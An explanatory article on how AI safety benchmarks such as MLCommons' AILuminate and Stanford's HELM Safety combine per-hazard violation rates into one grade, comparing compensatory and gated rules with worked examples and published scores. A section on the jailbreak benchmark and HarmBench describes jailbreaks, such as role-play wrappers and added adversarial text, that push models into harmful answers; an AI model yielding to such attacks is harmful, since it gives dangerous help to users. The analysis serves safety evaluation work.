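# How published AI safety benchmarks and ratings combine separate results into one grade

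## What does it mean to combine safety results into one grade?

An AI safety benchmark measures how often an AI system produces harmful output, using a fixed set of test prompts and a method for judging the answers. Most benchmarks test more than one kind of harm. AILuminate, published by the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, tests twelve, including defamation, hate, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. Company ratings similarly score an AI developer on several areas of practice. In both cases, the publisher usually combines the separate results into one overall grade. A practical reason, according to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) in *AILuminate*, is that people without technical training want a yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a system or release it.

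An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several results into one. Only some rules let a strong result in one area make up for a weak result in another. A system that often helps people build weapons might therefore get a good grade under one rule and the lowest possible grade under another, based on the same answers.

A hazard category is one kind of harm that a benchmark tests separately. The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an international standard's definition of a hazard as a "source or situation with a potential for harm". Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences, and benchmarks of this type do not measure it. An evaluator, usually one or more language models, labels each response as violating or nonviolating under the benchmark's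 safety standard, and the violation rate is the percentage of violating responses. A model can have a 2% violation rate for both defamation and indiscriminate weapons, although few people would think the two failures equally serious.

### From one response to a whole benchmark

Vidgen and colleagues distinguish three levels at which results are combined, each with its own rule. For a single test item, the evaluator decides whether one response is unsafe. For a category, those decisions become a percentage. For the whole benchmark, the category results become the overall grade.

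Because each level has its own rule, a strict rule at one level can be followed by a lenient one at the level above. For example, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for assembling evidence under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Users of its dashboard can choose between "mean" and "worst-case" aggregation. In worst-case mode, the software keeps only a model's lowest score on each item across the test conditions, then averages those lowest scores over a cluster of items. A model cannot make up for failing an item under one condition by passing it under another, but good results on other items still raise the cluster's score.

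### The rules and their formulas

Suppose a benchmark has K categories. In category k, the system gives nₖ responses, of which vₖ violate the standard. Its violation rate in that category is rₖ = vₖ / nₖ, and its safety score is sₖ = 1 − rₖ.

The pooled rate divides all violations by all responses, Σvₖ / Σnₖ, so categories with more prompts count for more. The unweighted mean, Σrₖ / K, counts every category equally. The gap between the two depends on how unevenly the prompts are spread across categories. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, 27,250 of the 43,090 prompts concerned hate, so that category would outweigh the other six combined in a pooled rate. Vidgen and colleagues report violation rates for their reference models that range from 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0% for sex-related crimes. The unweighted mean of these rates is 1.09%, and the pooled rate is 1.16%.

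A weighted mean, Σwₖrₖ, gives each category a weight wₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The pooled rate is the special case in which each weight is the category's share of the prompts, and the unweighted mean is the case in which each weight is 1/K. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) points out that equal weighting still commits the publisher to the view that all the components are worth the same.

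The harmonic mean of K scores sₖ is K / Σ(1/sₖ). A reciprocal grows quickly as the score approaches zero, so one very low score lowers the harmonic mean much more than it would lower a plain average. The geometric mean, the K-th root of the product of the scores, behaves similarly but more mildly. Both work as intended only on safety scores, where high is good. With violation rates, they would pull the result towards the category in which the system does best.

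The worst-category rule sets the overall result to that of the least safe category, which is max(rₖ), or min(sₖ) in terms of safety scores. If the publisher has already converted each category's rate into a named grade, the overall grade is the lowest of them. Decision analysts call this approach maximin. RAND's *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* lists it with additive weighting among the established ways to choose between options with many attributes.

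Under the last rule, the publisher or developer sets a limit tₖ for each category and checks whether rₖ exceeds tₖ in any of them. The result is a yes or a no. The rule also works for quantities other than violation rates, such as the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's frontier safety framework calls for safeguards.

### Where "compensatory" comes from

A rule for combining results is compensatory if a better result in one category can make up for a worse result in another. It is gated if one category's result can determine the overall grade regardless of the others. The harmonic and geometric means are partly compensatory, because they allow offsetting, but the lower a score is, the larger the gain needed elsewhere to offset a further drop.

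The distinction is much older than AI benchmarks. Psychologists studying judgment had usually assumed that people weight each attribute of an option and add up the results. Einhorn (1970), in *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making*, compared other models with this linear one and found that they fitted certain decision data better. One was the conjunctive model, in which an option has to clear a separate cut-off on every attribute. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, reports that Einhorn also found the conjunctive strategy suited to decisions in which wrongly accepting something is a serious error. A rule that applies a consequence when a system crosses the threshold in any one category is also conjunctive, because the system avoids the consequence only if it stays within the limit in every category.

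Researchers who study composite indicators, such as the indices that rank countries on competitiveness or sustainable development, took up the same idea and called it compensability. The OECD handbook defines it as the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on one criterion with a large enough advantage on another. Its example is two imaginary countries scored on four equally weighted indicators. One country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have a plain average of 6, although living conditions in the two places would be very different. Their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Using the geometric mean also gives a country with a weak spot more reason to work on it, because one extra point on the second indicator raises the uneven country's result by 19% and the even country's by only 4%.

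The handbook also explains that weights in a sum set how much of a change in one component offsets a change in another, although people who set them tend to think they are recording each component's importance. If indiscriminate weapons have a weight of 0.4 and hate 0.2, a two-point drop in the hate rate offsets a one-point rise in the weapons rate. With a larger weight on weapons, offsetting the same rise takes a larger drop in the hate rate, but the sum still allows it. Where the analyst thinks that no gain in one dimension should make up for a loss in another, the handbook advises against both the arithmetic and the geometric mean.

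### Two systems with the same average

The table applies each rule to two hypothetical systems, tested on a benchmark with four categories of equal size. System A has a violation rate of 2% in every category. System B has a rate of 8% in the fourth category and 0% in the other three. The last column gives the highest violation rate a system could have in the fourth category, with no violations in the other three, and still do as well as System A.

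| Rule | Formula | System A | System B | Highest fourth-category rate that matches A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | Σvₖ / Σnₖ | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Unweighted mean | Σrₖ / K | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Weighted mean (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | Σwₖrₖ | 2% | 3.2% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of safety scores | (Πsₖ)^(1/K) | 0.980 | 0.979 | 7.8% |
| Harmonic mean of safety scores | K / Σ(1/sₖ) | 0.980 | 0.979 | 7.5% |
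| Worst-category rule | max(rₖ) | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| Threshold of 4% in any one category | rₖ > 4% for some k | not crossed | crossed | 4% |

When scores lie close together, the harmonic mean is practically the same rule as the plain mean, despite its reputation for penalizing weak spots. It falls below the plain mean by roughly the scores' variance divided by their mean. System B's four scores have a variance of 0.0012, so the harmonic mean lowers its score by only about 0.001. Clean results in three categories offset an 8% violation rate in the fourth under the plain mean, and a 7.5% rate under the harmonic mean.

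A harmonic mean penalizes one weak category heavily only when a system fails it badly, and few well-trained chatbots fail that badly. If three categories score 1 and the fourth scores 0.5, the plain mean is 0.875 and the harmonic mean is 0.80. If the fourth scores 0.1, they are 0.775 and 0.31. Publishers who choose a harmonic mean to make one bad category visible should therefore first check what range their scores fall in.

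*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models handle very long texts, offers evidence from real scores. It combines three category scores by a harmonic mean, and its developers recalculated the results for 26 models under other rules. Switching to the plain or the geometric mean left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, where 1 means an identical order. Taking the minimum disturbed it somewhat more, with correlations of 0.945 and 0.988 at the two text lengths. The scores measure ability rather than safety, and a stable ranking does not guarantee stable grades, but the pattern matches the table: the larger break lies between averages of any kind and the minimum. (For a model scoring 90, 90 and 30, the paper gives a harmonic mean of 50.6. Its own formula gives 54.0, against a plain mean of 70.)

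### Why "noncompensatory" is a slippery word

Writers disagree about which rules count as "non-compensatory". *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to its weighted geometric mean because strong components cannot make up for one that is close to zero. That is correct near zero, but near 1, where System B scores, a geometric mean lets strong components offset weak ones nearly as much as a plain average does. The OECD handbook therefore treats the geometric mean as an in-between solution.

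The formal definition in decision theory is far stricter. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, calls a preference between two options noncompensatory if it depends only on which attributes favour each option, not on the size of the differences. Lexicographic ordering meets this definition because it compares options on the most important attribute and uses the next only to break a tie. A majority count, in which the option that does better on more attributes wins, also meets it.

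The worst-category rule does not fit the textbook definition of "noncompensatory", because its verdict depends on how high the worst rate is. The majority count does fit. It would rank System B above System A because B does better in three of the four categories, even if B violated the standard on every prompt in the fourth. Since a rule can meet the definition and still hide a catastrophic result, "gated" is the safer word for rules under which one category can decide the outcome.

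### Grades and triggers

A grade describes a system, while a trigger requires somebody to act, for example by withholding a release or adding a safeguard. A grade has to put many systems in a sensible order, and it may be acceptable for good results in one category to offset bad results in another. A system with slightly more privacy violations and far fewer violations elsewhere may well be better overall. A trigger has to go off when the condition it guards against occurs, so it fails if good results in unrelated categories can prevent that.

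*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any positive weights, a weighted mean can rank a system that completely fails a critical dimension above one that doesn't. If the critical dimension has weight w, a system that scores zero on it and 1 on everything else has a weighted mean of 1 − w. It therefore ranks above a system that scores just below 1 − w on every dimension. With four equally weighted categories, for example, a system that violates the standard on every weapons prompt and on no others scores 0.75, and ranks above a system that scores 0.74 in every category. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that have met the safety constraint, but should not be used to decide whether they meet it.

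Public administration has for some time screened options against minimum standards before scoring them. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* recommends mainly compensatory methods, in which a strong score on one criterion can offset a weak score on another. It notes that analysts can limit this offsetting by setting an absolute minimum on each criterion and removing the options that miss it before scoring starts. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, which is also British guidance, includes a similar filter, in which analysts rate each choice red, amber or green against critical success factors and dismiss any rated red.

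Publishers do not fully control whether a grade becomes a trigger, because anyone can make it one by attaching a consequence to it. A single grade meant to help people decide whether to buy or release a system encourages them to do this. A buyer who accepts any system with an average violation rate below 2.5% will accept both System A and System B, but a buyer who sets a limit of 4% in each category will reject System B.

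## How does AILuminate turn its hazard results into one grade?

MLCommons has used two aggregation rules for its safety benchmark. Version 0.5, a trial release from April 2024, used a gated rule, under which a system's overall grade was the grade of its least safe hazard category. In version 1.0, the rule is compensatory because MLCommons adds up the violations from all categories and grades the total.

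### Version 0.5: the least safe category decides

Vidgen and colleagues tested 13 openly available chat models on seven hazard categories. They left out the models' names because they wanted to show how the method worked, and they warned against using the results to judge any model. Llama Guard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe text, labelled 4.8% of the 560,170 responses unsafe. The percentage of unsafe responses in each category determined its grade on a five-grade scale from "Low risk" to "High risk".

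The working group spent a lot of time on how to set the cut-offs between grades and considered three options. Fixed cut-offs are easy to understand, but there was little evidence about where to put them, and a tolerable rate for one hazard might be intolerable for another. Ranking the systems against each other doesn't show how safe any of them is, and a safe system can rank low because the others are safer. Comparing each system with a reference system allows the cut-offs to differ between categories, but somebody has to choose the reference.

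A grade of "low risk" required a rate of unsafe responses of 0.1% or less. The other four grades depended on how a system's rate compared with a reference. To set the reference, MLCommons picked three open models of similar size that performed well on general tasks, and used the highest rate among them in each category.

The overall grade was the lowest of the seven category grades. Vidgen and colleagues mention two alternatives, the most frequent grade and the highest grade, and say they chose the lowest to reduce the risk of overstating a system's safety. In its reports on individual systems, MLCommons explained that "a model is only as safe as its weakest area".

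Five of the 13 systems were High risk overall, four were Moderate and four were Moderate-Low. Only three were High risk in every category. The other two did better in at least one category but were still High risk overall. One of them, System Under Test 7, was High risk for indiscriminate weapons, hate and violent crimes, Moderate-High for non-violent crimes and for suicide and self-harm, and Moderate for child sexual exploitation and sex-related crimes. Using its most frequent category grade as the overall grade would also have made it High risk, while using its best category grade would have made it Moderate.

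A pooled rate would have been a poor choice for this set of prompts, because 63% of them concerned hate. A system could match the reference in six categories but give unsafe responses to 10% of the weapons prompts, about 33 times the reference rate. Its pooled rate would be 1.68%, or 1.4 times the reference's 1.16%, which falls within "Moderate risk". The rule MLCommons actually used would have rated this system "High risk".

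Pooling would have helped System 7 much less, because one of its failures was in the hate category. High risk in that category means that at least 5.2% of its responses to 27,250 prompts were unsafe. Adding up the lowest rates that fit its seven grades gives a pooled rate of at least 3.8%, or 3.3 times the reference, which would be Moderate-High risk at best.

Even in version 0.5, the strict rule applied only when combining categories into the overall grade. Within each category, Vidgen and colleagues pooled prompts written to represent different kinds of user. The suicide and self-harm category, for example, combined 720 prompts from typical users with 1,090 from vulnerable users. Many systems gave unsafe responses more often to malicious or vulnerable users than to typical ones, so pooling let safer responses to typical users partly offset unsafe responses to vulnerable users.

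The overall grade could also depend on very few responses. The reference rate of 0.3% for indiscriminate weapons amounts to about seven unsafe responses out of 2,290, and 28 were enough for High risk. Llama Guard was not accurate enough to make such counts reliable. Human annotators checked 660 responses that it had labelled unsafe and agreed with only 358 of the labels. They also found 88 unsafe responses among 660 that it had labelled safe.

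### How version 1.0 calculates a grade

Version 1.0 adds five categories: defamation, intellectual property, privacy, sexual content and specialized advice. The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category in each language, according to MLCommons' FAQ *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* The pooled rate therefore equals the unweighted mean of the 12 category rates, and no category can dominate it as hate would have in version 0.5.

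Ghosh and colleagues describe the calculation in three steps. First, they calculate the system's pooled rate, S. Next, they divide it by the reference system's rate:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

Finally, AILuminate converts the result into one of five named grades. It uses the ratio S* for every grade except Excellent, which depends on the system's own rate S. It also grades each hazard category the same way, using only the responses to that category's prompts.

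| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Best grade | Low risk: 0.1% unsafe or less | Excellent: 0.1% violating or less |
| Second grade | Moderate-Low: up to 0.5 times the reference | Very Good: up to 0.5 times the reference |
| Middle grade | Moderate: similar to the reference | Good: between 0.5 and 1.5 times |
| Fourth grade | Moderate-High: 2 to 4 times | Fair: from 1.5 to below 3 times |
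| Lowest grade | High risk: 4 times or more | Poor: 3 times or more |
| Reference rate | Highest of three open models with good general performance | Higher of the two safest accessible systems |
| Overall grade | Lowest category grade | Grade of the pooled rate |

Version 1.0 grades categories more strictly relative to the reference than version 0.5 did. A system with 3.5 times the reference rate for hate would have been Moderate-High risk in version 0.5 but is Poor in version 1.0. The overall grade became more lenient in one respect, because a Poor grade in one category no longer makes the whole system Poor.

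MLCommons has not published a reason for this change. Ghosh and colleagues explain the new calculation in their section on grading, but do not mention there that version 0.5 used another rule. Neither that section nor the one on limitations discusses what the switch gives up. They list possible improvements to the grading, including better error estimates, a severity scale instead of a yes-or-no judgment, and separate grades for different types of user or attack, but do not list a return to the lowest category grade.

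### The reference system

Ghosh and colleagues define an accessible system as one with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the higher violation rate of the two accessible systems that do best on the benchmark. It does this separately for the overall rate and for each category. This guarantees that at least two accessible systems get an overall grade of Good or better, which shows other developers that the grade is achievable.

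The standard should rise over time as safer small models replace the current reference. A system could then drop from Good to Fair even if its own answers have not changed. Only the 0.1% limit for Excellent is fixed. To encourage progress, Ghosh and colleagues set it far beyond what systems achieved at the time.

Because the reference is chosen separately for each category, a system can be Good in all 12 categories but Fair overall. Suppose the two accessible systems are A and B. A has a violation rate of 20% in six categories and 10% in the other six, and B has the reverse. The reference rate is then 20% in every category but 15% overall, because A and B each average 15%. A new system with a rate of 24% everywhere would have 1.2 times the reference rate in each category, which is Good, and 1.6 times the reference rate overall, which is Fair.

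An overall grade below every category grade is probably rare, since it requires two reference systems with quite different weaknesses. But because it is possible, readers cannot work out the overall grade from the 12 category grades alone, as they could in version 0.5 by taking the lowest.

### A "Good" system with a "Poor" category

Suppose the reference system has a violation rate of 1.5% in every category and overall. Another system has a rate of 0.5% in eleven categories and 12% in the twelfth, say indiscriminate weapons. With 1,000 prompts per category, the second system produces 5 violations in each of the eleven categories and 120 in the twelfth. That is 175 violations in 12,000 responses, a pooled rate of 1.46%.

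That is 0.97 times the reference rate, so the system's overall grade is Good. It gets Very Good in the eleven safer categories, where its rate is a third of the reference rate, and Poor in the twelfth, where its rate is eight times the reference rate. Version 0.5 would have rated it High risk overall, because its rate in the twelfth category is well above that version's limit of four times the reference rate.

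The twelfth category could get considerably worse without changing the overall grade. The system stays Good as long as it has fewer than 270 violations in total, so its violation rate in the failed category could rise to 21.4%. If the other eleven categories had no violations, it could rise to 26.9%, almost 18 times the reference rate. A system can also be graded Very Good despite a serious failure, because that grade allows 90 violations in total and all of them could be in one category. That category's rate would be 9%, which is six times the reference rate, and three times is already enough for a Poor grade.

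Even an Excellent grade allows good results in some hazard categories to offset worse results in another. It permits 12 violations in 12,000 responses. If all 12 concerned weapons, the violation rate for weapons would be 1.2%, which is only slightly better than the reference and would earn a category grade of Good.

These margins grow with the number of categories. Each of four equally weighted categories adds a quarter of its failure rate to the overall rate, compared with a twelfth if there are 12 categories. MLCommons made the benchmark more complete by testing more hazards, but this also reduced each hazard's effect on the overall grade.

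MLCommons publishes category grades alongside the overall grade, so anyone who reads a system's full report can find the Poor category. But the overall grade is meant for readers who want a simple yes or no. MLCommons's question-and-answer page describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot. A buyer who relied on that description would accept the system in the example.

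### What the published cut-offs allow

The real reference rates are much higher than the illustrative 1.5%. The report on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini from MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* gives the cut-offs between grades for each category. For indiscriminate weapons, Very Good ends at 12.2%, Good at 36.6% and Fair at 73.2%. Since Fair ends at three times the reference rate, the reference system must have a rate of 24.4%. The same calculation gives 11.1% for hate, the lowest of the 12 categories, and an average of 18.7% across all of them. The report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku lists the same weapons cut-offs.

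A system can therefore be graded Good on weapons even if the evaluator marks more than a third of its responses to the weapons prompts as violating. It is graded Poor only when that share reaches nearly three quarters. Very Good covers rates from 12.2% down to just above 0.1%, so a system with a 12% violation rate on weapons gets the same category grade as one with 0.2%.

The category rates also limit how high or low the overall reference rate can be, since it is the higher of the two accessible systems' averages. Neither system's rate is above the reference rate in any category, so the overall reference rate can be at most 18.7%. In each category, the two systems' rates add up to at least the reference rate, so the higher average must be at least half of 18.7%, or 9.35%.

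These limits are enough to grade a hypothetical system that violates the standard on every weapons prompt and on 6% of the prompts in the other eleven categories. Its pooled rate is 13.8%, which is 1.48 times the lowest possible reference rate and 0.74 times the highest. Both ratios fall within the Good range, so under version 1.0 a chatbot that complied with every request about weapons of mass destruction could get a Good overall grade. None of the systems that MLCommons tested is known to behave like this.

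### Evaluator error

Real violation rates are probably lower than the published cut-offs suggest. MLCommons tuned the version 1.0 evaluator, a group of language models, to miss as few violating responses as possible, which results in a high rate of false alarms. Ghosh and colleagues consider evaluator error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. Prompt selection and randomness in a system's responses add further uncertainty.

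Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters much less for the grades, because the same evaluator also judges the reference system. A shared error cancels out of a ratio if it multiplies both rates by the same factor. But false alarms add a similar number of percentage points to both rates, because they come from harmless responses, which make up most of the output of both systems. This pulls the ratio towards 1.

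Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evaluator catches every real violation but also flags 10% of harmless responses. In the worked example, the reference system's measured rate rises from 1.5% to 11.35%, and the failed category's rate rises from 12% to 20.8%. The failed category's ratio drops from 8 to 1.8, and its grade improves from Poor to Fair. In the other eleven categories, the ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.92, and the grade falls from Very Good to Good. The false flags therefore make a system that is excellent in eleven categories and terrible in one look fairly ordinary in all twelve, even to a reader who checks the category grades.

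The error also differs between systems. Ghosh and colleagues use how often the evaluator makes each kind of mistake to calculate upper and lower limits for a system's rate. They report that the range between these limits can span several grades and is wider for less safe systems.

Category grades have another weakness. MLCommons assigns every violation to the category of the prompt that produced it. A prompt about defamation might produce a response that defames nobody but helps the user commit a crime, and the benchmark would still count it under defamation. A response that endorses violence against an ethnic group may also belong in two categories. These problems don't affect the pooled rate, as long as the evaluator finds the violation. Under a worst-category rule, misfiled violations could change the overall grade, which would also be more open to random error than the pooled rate because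 it depends on fewer responses.

### What the published results show

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the English results of version 1.0 for 15 systems. None is graded Excellent, four are Very Good, eight are Good, two are Fair and one is Poor. The Poor system is OLMo 7b, an older model from a nonprofit organization. MLCommons included it as a control because its developers had done less to make it safe.

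| Overall grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8b, Phi 3.5 Mini, Ministral 8B with moderation, Mistral Large with moderation |
| Fair | Ministral 8B, Mistral Large |
| Poor | OLMo 7b |

Under version 0.5's rule, no system could have an overall grade better than its worst category grade. The overall grades don't show how many of these 15 systems have a worse grade in some category. As many as 14 could, since only OLMo already has the lowest possible grade. Anyone choosing between the four Very Good systems for a use in which one hazard matters most, such as a mental health service, would need to compare their grades for that hazard.

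An AILuminate grade applies only to the configuration that was tested. Ministral 8B and Mistral Large are both graded Fair on their own and Good with Mistral's output moderation, which filters responses before the user sees them. A company that installs either model without the moderation therefore can't rely on the Good grade.

insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported in February the benchmark's first extension to another language. MLCommons lists three systems in the French results. Mistral Large with moderation is graded Very Good, one grade higher than in English, and Gemma 2 9b is graded Good, one grade lower. MLCommons also names systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that qualified for testing but are missing from the results because their providers prohibit benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit them. A developer who expects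 a bad grade can therefore prevent its publication, whatever rule is used to combine the results.

The MLCommons question-and-answer page refers to version 1.1 of the safety benchmark, but in June 2026 its main page still described the benchmark as version 1.0. The grade bands are the same on both pages, and nothing on either page suggests that MLCommons has returned to using the lowest category grade as the overall grade.

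### The jailbreak benchmark and its resilience gap

The safety benchmark uses fairly simple prompts, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert attacker would get many more violations out of the same systems. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for this. A jailbreak is a user's input that is meant to get around a system's safety constraints, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a role-play. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, measure how much less safe a system becomes when users try widely known jailbreaks on it:

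Resilience gap = safe rate without jailbreaks − safe rate with jailbreaks

The safe rate is the percentage of responses that do not violate the standard. The resilience gap compares one system under two conditions, using the same evaluator and five grades for both. Goel and colleagues calculate the gap for each hazard category and overall.

The gap is informative only alongside the two rates that produced it, because an unsafe system can also have a small gap. A system whose safe rate falls from 50% to 45% has a smaller gap than one whose safe rate falls from 95% to 85%, but the second is far safer under attack.

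MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives results for 39 anonymized text-to-text systems. Jailbreaks lowered the grades of 35 systems, and no system graded above Good under attack. Of the 35, 29 fell by one grade and six fell by two, five of them from Good to Poor. The Good range ended at a violation rate of 23.1% and the Poor range began at 46.3%, so each of those five had a resilience gap (the rise in violation rate under attack) of at least 23 percentage points.

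Four systems kept their grades under jailbreak attack, but according to MLCommons, none of the 39 matched its original safety score. The Good band covers violation rates from 7.7% to 23.1%, so a system's rate can double within the band without changing its grade.

Like the overall grade in version 1.0, the overall gap can obscure a serious failure in one category. Suppose a system has a violation rate of 10% in each of 12 equally large categories, and jailbreaks raise the rate for indiscriminate weapons to 70% without affecting the other eleven. The gap is 60 points for weapons but only 5 points overall. The overall violation rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the system's grade remains Good during the attack.

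Goel and colleagues recommend that organizations set the largest acceptable gap for each hazard before they release a system. Under a gated rule like this, with a limit of 20 points per hazard, for example, the 60-point gap for weapons would block the release regardless of the results in the other eleven categories. However, MLCommons warns that the evaluator in version 0.5 makes too many errors for high-stakes use, so the measurements are not yet good enough for release decisions. MLCommons planned to publish version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 its main page still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

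## What do the averages in HELM Safety and similar benchmarks hide?

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines scores more simply than AILuminate, with no reference system or named grades. A model's overall result is the unweighted mean of its scores on five existing datasets, each scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues chose the datasets to cover six risks: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception.

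| Dataset | What a model has to do | Risks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Answer multiple-choice questions without falling back on a stereotype | Discrimination | 58,492 questions |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refuse short, obviously harmful requests | Sexual content, violence | 100 prompts |
| HarmBench | Refuse requests for help with harms such as harassment, chemical weapons and misinformation | Deception, fraud, violence, harassment | 321 prompts |
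| AnthropicRedTeam | Respond safely to prompts that testers wrote to provoke harmful output | All except fraud | 38,961 prompts |
| XSTest | Refuse harmful prompts, but answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous | Discrimination, violence, fraud | 450 prompts |

HELM scores BBQ by checking whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. For the other four datasets, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B rate how harmless each response is, and HELM averages their ratings.

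### Datasets are not hazard categories

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets cover violence, and none covers only fraud, so neither the five scores nor their mean shows how a model handles fraud. A worst-category rule would identify the dataset on which a model does worst, but that dataset may contain several kinds of harm.

Each dataset score is itself an average, so good results can offset bad ones within a dataset and again across datasets. Suppose a tenth of the HarmBench prompts were about chemical weapons, and a model failed all of them but handled everything else perfectly. Its HarmBench score would be 0.90 and its overall average would be 0.98.

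The unweighted mean prevents the largest dataset from dominating. In a pooled rate, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would supply 99% of the responses at the sizes in the table. But the unweighted mean also gives the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, the smallest dataset, as much weight as all of BBQ.

A reader who sees only the average can still work out how low the lowest score could be. If K scores between 0 and 1 have an average of A, none can be lower than 1 − K(1 − A), which is what the lowest score would be if all the others were perfect. For HELM Safety, which averages five scores, an average of 0.98 guarantees that every score is at least 0.90, but an average of 0.84 guarantees only that every score is at least 0.20.

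### HarmBench and the November 2025 scores

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected HELM Safety scores for models from six developers.

| Model | HarmBench | Range on the other four | Average of all five | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
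| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 differ by 0.14 in their average scores but by 0.57 in their lowest scores. However, ranking the models by lowest score instead of average only swaps Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, which are within 0.01 of each other on both measures.

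The order is stable because every model scored at least 0.92 on the other four datasets. The models differed much only on HarmBench, so it largely determined the ranking under either rule. HarmBench accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the averages of GPT-5 and Grok 4. Averaging preserved the ranking but shrank the differences, because HarmBench counts for only a fifth of the mean.

A harmonic mean falls between the two. Grok 4 would score 0.74 and GPT-5 would stay at 0.98, a gap of 0.24.

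A buyer's decision can change even if the ranking doesn't. All six models would pass if the buyer required an average of at least 0.80, but only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would pass if the buyer required 0.80 on every dataset. A buyer who saw only the averages, which are all above 0.83, might not notice this difference.

HarmBench scores also look better on HELM than they would under attack. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page in a catalogue of benchmark data, HELM gives each harmful request to the model directly, while the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to the requests. Grok 4's score of 0.40 therefore comes from requests without jailbreaks.

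Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench prompts to which an automated method had added text meant to defeat the safeguards. Scores were 25.9% lower on average than without the added text. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.63 to 0.28, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.98 to 0.88. The five-dataset mean does not include this separate test.

### The May 2026 scores and a zero on BBQ

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists newer scores for eight models, retrieved on 31 May. HELM stopped active development the next day. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, its leaderboards will stay online but receive no new evaluations, so these are among the last scores HELM Safety will have.

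| Model | Published average | Lowest score | Average without BBQ | Lowest without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.98 | 0.94 (BBQ) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 (XSTest) | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.94 (three datasets) | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.63 (BBQ) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.00 (BBQ) | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.46 (XSTest) | 0.77 | 0.46 |
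| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.49 (BBQ) | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.67 | 0.14 (BBQ) | 0.81 | 0.47 |

HarmBench scores no longer explain most of the differences. Grok 4.3 scored 0.91 on HarmBench, up from Grok 4's 0.40, but the overall average rose only from 0.84 to 0.87 because the BBQ score fell from 0.94 to 0.63. The small rise in the average hides that xAI's newer model was far better at refusing harmful requests and much worse on a test of social bias.

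Some of the BBQ scores probably don't measure bias. Each question has three answers, so a model that guessed at random would score about 0.33, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 and Mistral Large 0.14. Because HELM requires an exact match, a model that gives the right answer in the wrong format gets no credit. Formatting errors seem a likelier explanation for these scores than extreme bias, especially since the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96.

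Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches the mean of its four scores other than its zero on BBQ. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and put Gemini seventh of eight models instead of level with Grok 4.3. Mistral's BBQ score of 0.14 is also below chance, but it is included in Mistral's average of 0.67. Leaving BBQ out for every model would raise Mistral's average to 0.81 and Grok 4.3's to 0.94, which is well above Gemini's 0.87.

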